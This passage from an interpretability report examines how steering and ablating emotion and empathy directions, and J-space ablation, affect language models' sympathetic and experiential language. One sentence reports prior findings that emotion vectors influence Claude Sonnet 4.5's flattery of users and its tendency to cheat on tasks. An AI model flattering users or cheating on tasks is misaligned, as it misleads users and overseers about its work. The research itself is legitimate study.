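| Phi-3, layer 12 | 5.20 | 20 | 3.8 | 100% |
| Phi-3, layer 8 | 2.61 | 20 | 7.7 | 90–100% |
| Dolphin, layer 16 | 1.68 | 10 | 6.0 | 30–50% |
| Dolphin, layer 12 | 0.99 | 10 | 10.1 | 30–50% |

Relative to how each model represents these texts, Dolphin at layer 12 received a push about six times as strong as Qwen did at layer 16. This difference in strength cannot be the whole explanation, because Phi-3 stayed mostly coherent at a ratio of 7.7 and Dolphin tolerated equally large pushes towards empathy. The coherence figures also come from simple checks for keywords and repetition. When a model prints nothing, this is a sign of general damage rather than a meaningful loss of empathy, and it gives little evidence about what the direction normally does.

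### Why steering can work where ablation does nothing

Steering often makes a much larger change than ablation. Jisun measured steering strength in standard deviations of the component along each direction, and steered by up to 8. In Qwen, the affective score rose by about 0.027 for each standard deviation of Resonance. If a typical activation has a component one standard deviation above zero, and the relationship is linear, removing that component would lower the score by only about 0.027. Fifteen prompts would be far too few to detect such a change, even if the model normally used the direction in every empathetic reply.

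The effect of ablation also depends on where zero falls relative to the component's usual values. Cadile measured the component along Phi-3's empathy direction for 12 replies. All the values were negative, between −10 and −24, and the more empathetic replies had less negative values. Directional ablation would set them all to zero, which would amount to steering towards empathy by 10 to 24 units, beyond the most empathetic reply in the sample. Mean ablation would avoid this problem by setting the component to its average.

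Steering and ablation would have different effects even if both changed the component by the same amount. A model may have several ways to produce a sympathetic reply, each sufficient on its own. Strengthening one can make the reply warmer, while removing it leaves the others in place. Later layers may also compensate for the removal. A direction can therefore be useful for controlling empathy without being necessary for empathetic replies.

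The reverse pattern appeared in Gemma, where removing Recognition lowered the classifier's cognitive score but adding it made no measurable difference. Gemma may already have used the direction as much as it could, or the classifier, which barely distinguishes degrees of understanding, may have missed an improvement.

### Removing emotion from a sentiment classifier

Detecting emotion is easier to score because the examples have labels. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models and tested whether the models could still classify text as positive or negative. This is only a rough test of detecting distress, since an angry product review and a message from a bereaved person are both negative.

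Khan and colleagues built directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation for the other seven from the average for that emotion. The eight vectors add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The researchers removed the subspace they span at one layer and compared the effect with that of removing 50 random seven-dimensional subspaces.

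The emotion subspace held much more of the activation than the random ones. In the smaller model, removing it changed 4.66% of the activation's squared length, compared with 0.77% for a random subspace. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10% and 0.35%. The researchers therefore also removed only a fraction β of the emotion component:

h' = h − β × (component of h in the emotion subspace)

The squared size of the change is proportional to β², so matching 0.77% in the smaller model requires a β of about √(0.77/4.66), or 0.41. In the larger model, the required β is about 0.21.

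| Accuracy on 600 tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Random subspace removed | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Emotion subspace removed | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Emotion subspace partly removed, to match the random change | 84.0% | 85.9% |

The emotion ablation lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.4 percentage points more than a random ablation of equal size in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. These differences amount to about 14 and 7 tweets, and both remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction.

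This matched test is fairer than the full ablation but less informative about whether empathetic responses need the emotion component, because it leaves most of that component in place. Khan and colleagues could instead have enlarged the control until it matched the full ablation, ideally using directions taken from the model's own activations.

It is also unclear whether the damage comes from losing emotion. The emotion subspace contained 57–59% of the squared length of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, so removing the subspace deletes much of that direction, whether or not the model infers a negative rating from sadness or anger. The emotion directions also included part of an axis that accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text. When the researchers removed that axis from the emotion directions before ablating them, the larger model lost 0.33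 points on film reviews instead of 4.17.

Khan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence its preferences, its flattery of users and its tendency to cheat on tasks. None of these is a measure of empathy towards a distressed user.

### Words of sympathy before the reply begins

The J-lens gives some evidence about when a model prepares a sympathetic reply. Gurnee and colleagues wrote nine prompts in which a user mentions a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. They tracked the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" in the J-lens readout at each token.

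The researchers compared a model that Anthropic had trained to act as an assistant with the base model it came from, which had only learned to predict text. In the trained model, at least one of the four words often ranked at or near the top while the model was still reading the user's message. This happened less often in the base model. Once the replies began, the words ranked highly in both models, and the replies expressed similar sympathy.

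The four words could reflect either detecting distress or preparing to respond. "Grief" could describe the user, while "sorry" looks more like the beginning of an answer. A related example favours the second interpretation. When a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of a painkiller, a dangerous dose, and that it had worked, the trained model's readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had asked for anything. The base model's readout at the same point included words such as "pain" and "feels". Training seems to make the model form the assistant's reaction while it reads the user's message.

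But this early reaction may not be necessary for the reply, since the base model wrote similar condolences with less sign of them in advance. The two models differ in many other ways, so an ablation would be a better test. Researchers could remove the vectors for the four words while the model reads the message and stop before it writes the reply, so that it could still produce the word "sorry". If the replies became less sympathetic, that would show that the early representation contributes to them.

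### Describing feelings without the J-space

In the strongest ablation result, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating the J-space in layers 38 to 54 sharply reduced experiential language when Claude models narrated their stream of consciousness, while matched-norm controls did not. An AI grader answered three yes-or-no questions about each reply's use of experiential language, and the researchers averaged the answers.

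The score also fell, though by less, when the researchers asked direct questions, such as what it was like to be the model at that moment.

The effect also appeared when the models described people other than themselves, such as someone opening a letter from a sender who had been silent for years, or waiting by the phone for news they dread. The ablated models' accounts were detailed and still about the person, but they resembled logs of events more than descriptions of an experience. This task is closer to empathy than self-report is, because the model has to imagine someone else's situation.

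The ablated models' short stories also contained less experiential language, such as descriptions of what characters feel. The stories were almost as good as usual, so poor writing does not seem to explain the change.

Disabling the 1% of attention heads that specialise in copying J-space content reduced experiential language about a third as much as the full ablation did. Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The researchers chose the heads using only the model's weights, not their role in emotional writing, so the result is fairly independent evidence that such writing uses J-space content.

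However, both interventions may remove vocabulary more than understanding. During the models' ordinary narration, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens tokens at 58% of the positions and layers examined, "thoughts" at 23% and "feeling" at 17%. The vector for "feeling" makes the model more likely to say that word, so removing it should make such language rarer even if the model still understands the situation. The ablation exempts only the words the model is most likely to say next, and the matched-norm controls use directions without the same link to words about experience. Neel Nanda's concern about removing words such as "fictional" before a model writes at length also applies here.

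The scoring could help distinguish these possibilities. An account can convey dread without naming it, for example by describing someone who repeatedly checks the phone and puts it down. If readers could still identify the person's emotion from the ablated model's accounts, the model would have lost a way of writing but not its understanding of the person. The loss would be more serious if readers could no longer identify the emotion.

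Running the ablation on actual requests for support would also be useful. The J-space account suggests that a stock condolence should survive, because the model can produce it from a familiar cue. A reply that depends on working out why someone cannot enter their father's flat should get worse by comparison. None of the fourteen tasks in the researchers' broadest ablation test requires either kind of reply.

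### What the results say about feeling

J-space ablation removes much of a model's language of feeling, but this does not show that it removes feelings. The intact model vividly describes an imaginary person waiting by the phone, while the ablated model describes the same person flatly. Since that person has no feelings to report, the flatter description does not show that any feelings have gone. The same loss of descriptive language could explain why the model's accounts of itself become flatter.

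The result does not show that the model has no feelings either. A person who lost the ability to describe emotions might still have them. Hugging Face likewise concludes that the J-space findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

Readouts of emotional words are also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues cite a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. So if "grief" is active while a model reads about a death, it may represent the user's grief rather than anything about the model's own state.

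According to attention schema theory, a system that says it is conscious is describing a simplified internal model of its own attention. Gurnee and colleagues report that words for thinking and feeling fill the J-space while Claude describes its experience, and that Claude's descriptions lose their experiential character when those words' vectors are removed. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a model that had learned how people write about their inner lives.

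When the researchers inserted the vector for "lightning" into Claude's activations and asked what it detected, it often reported lightning. This is evidence that Claude can sometimes report what it represents internally. Showing that representing an emotion involves feeling one would take a different kind of evidence, and under theories that tie consciousness to a biological brain, no result about a model's computations would be sufficient.
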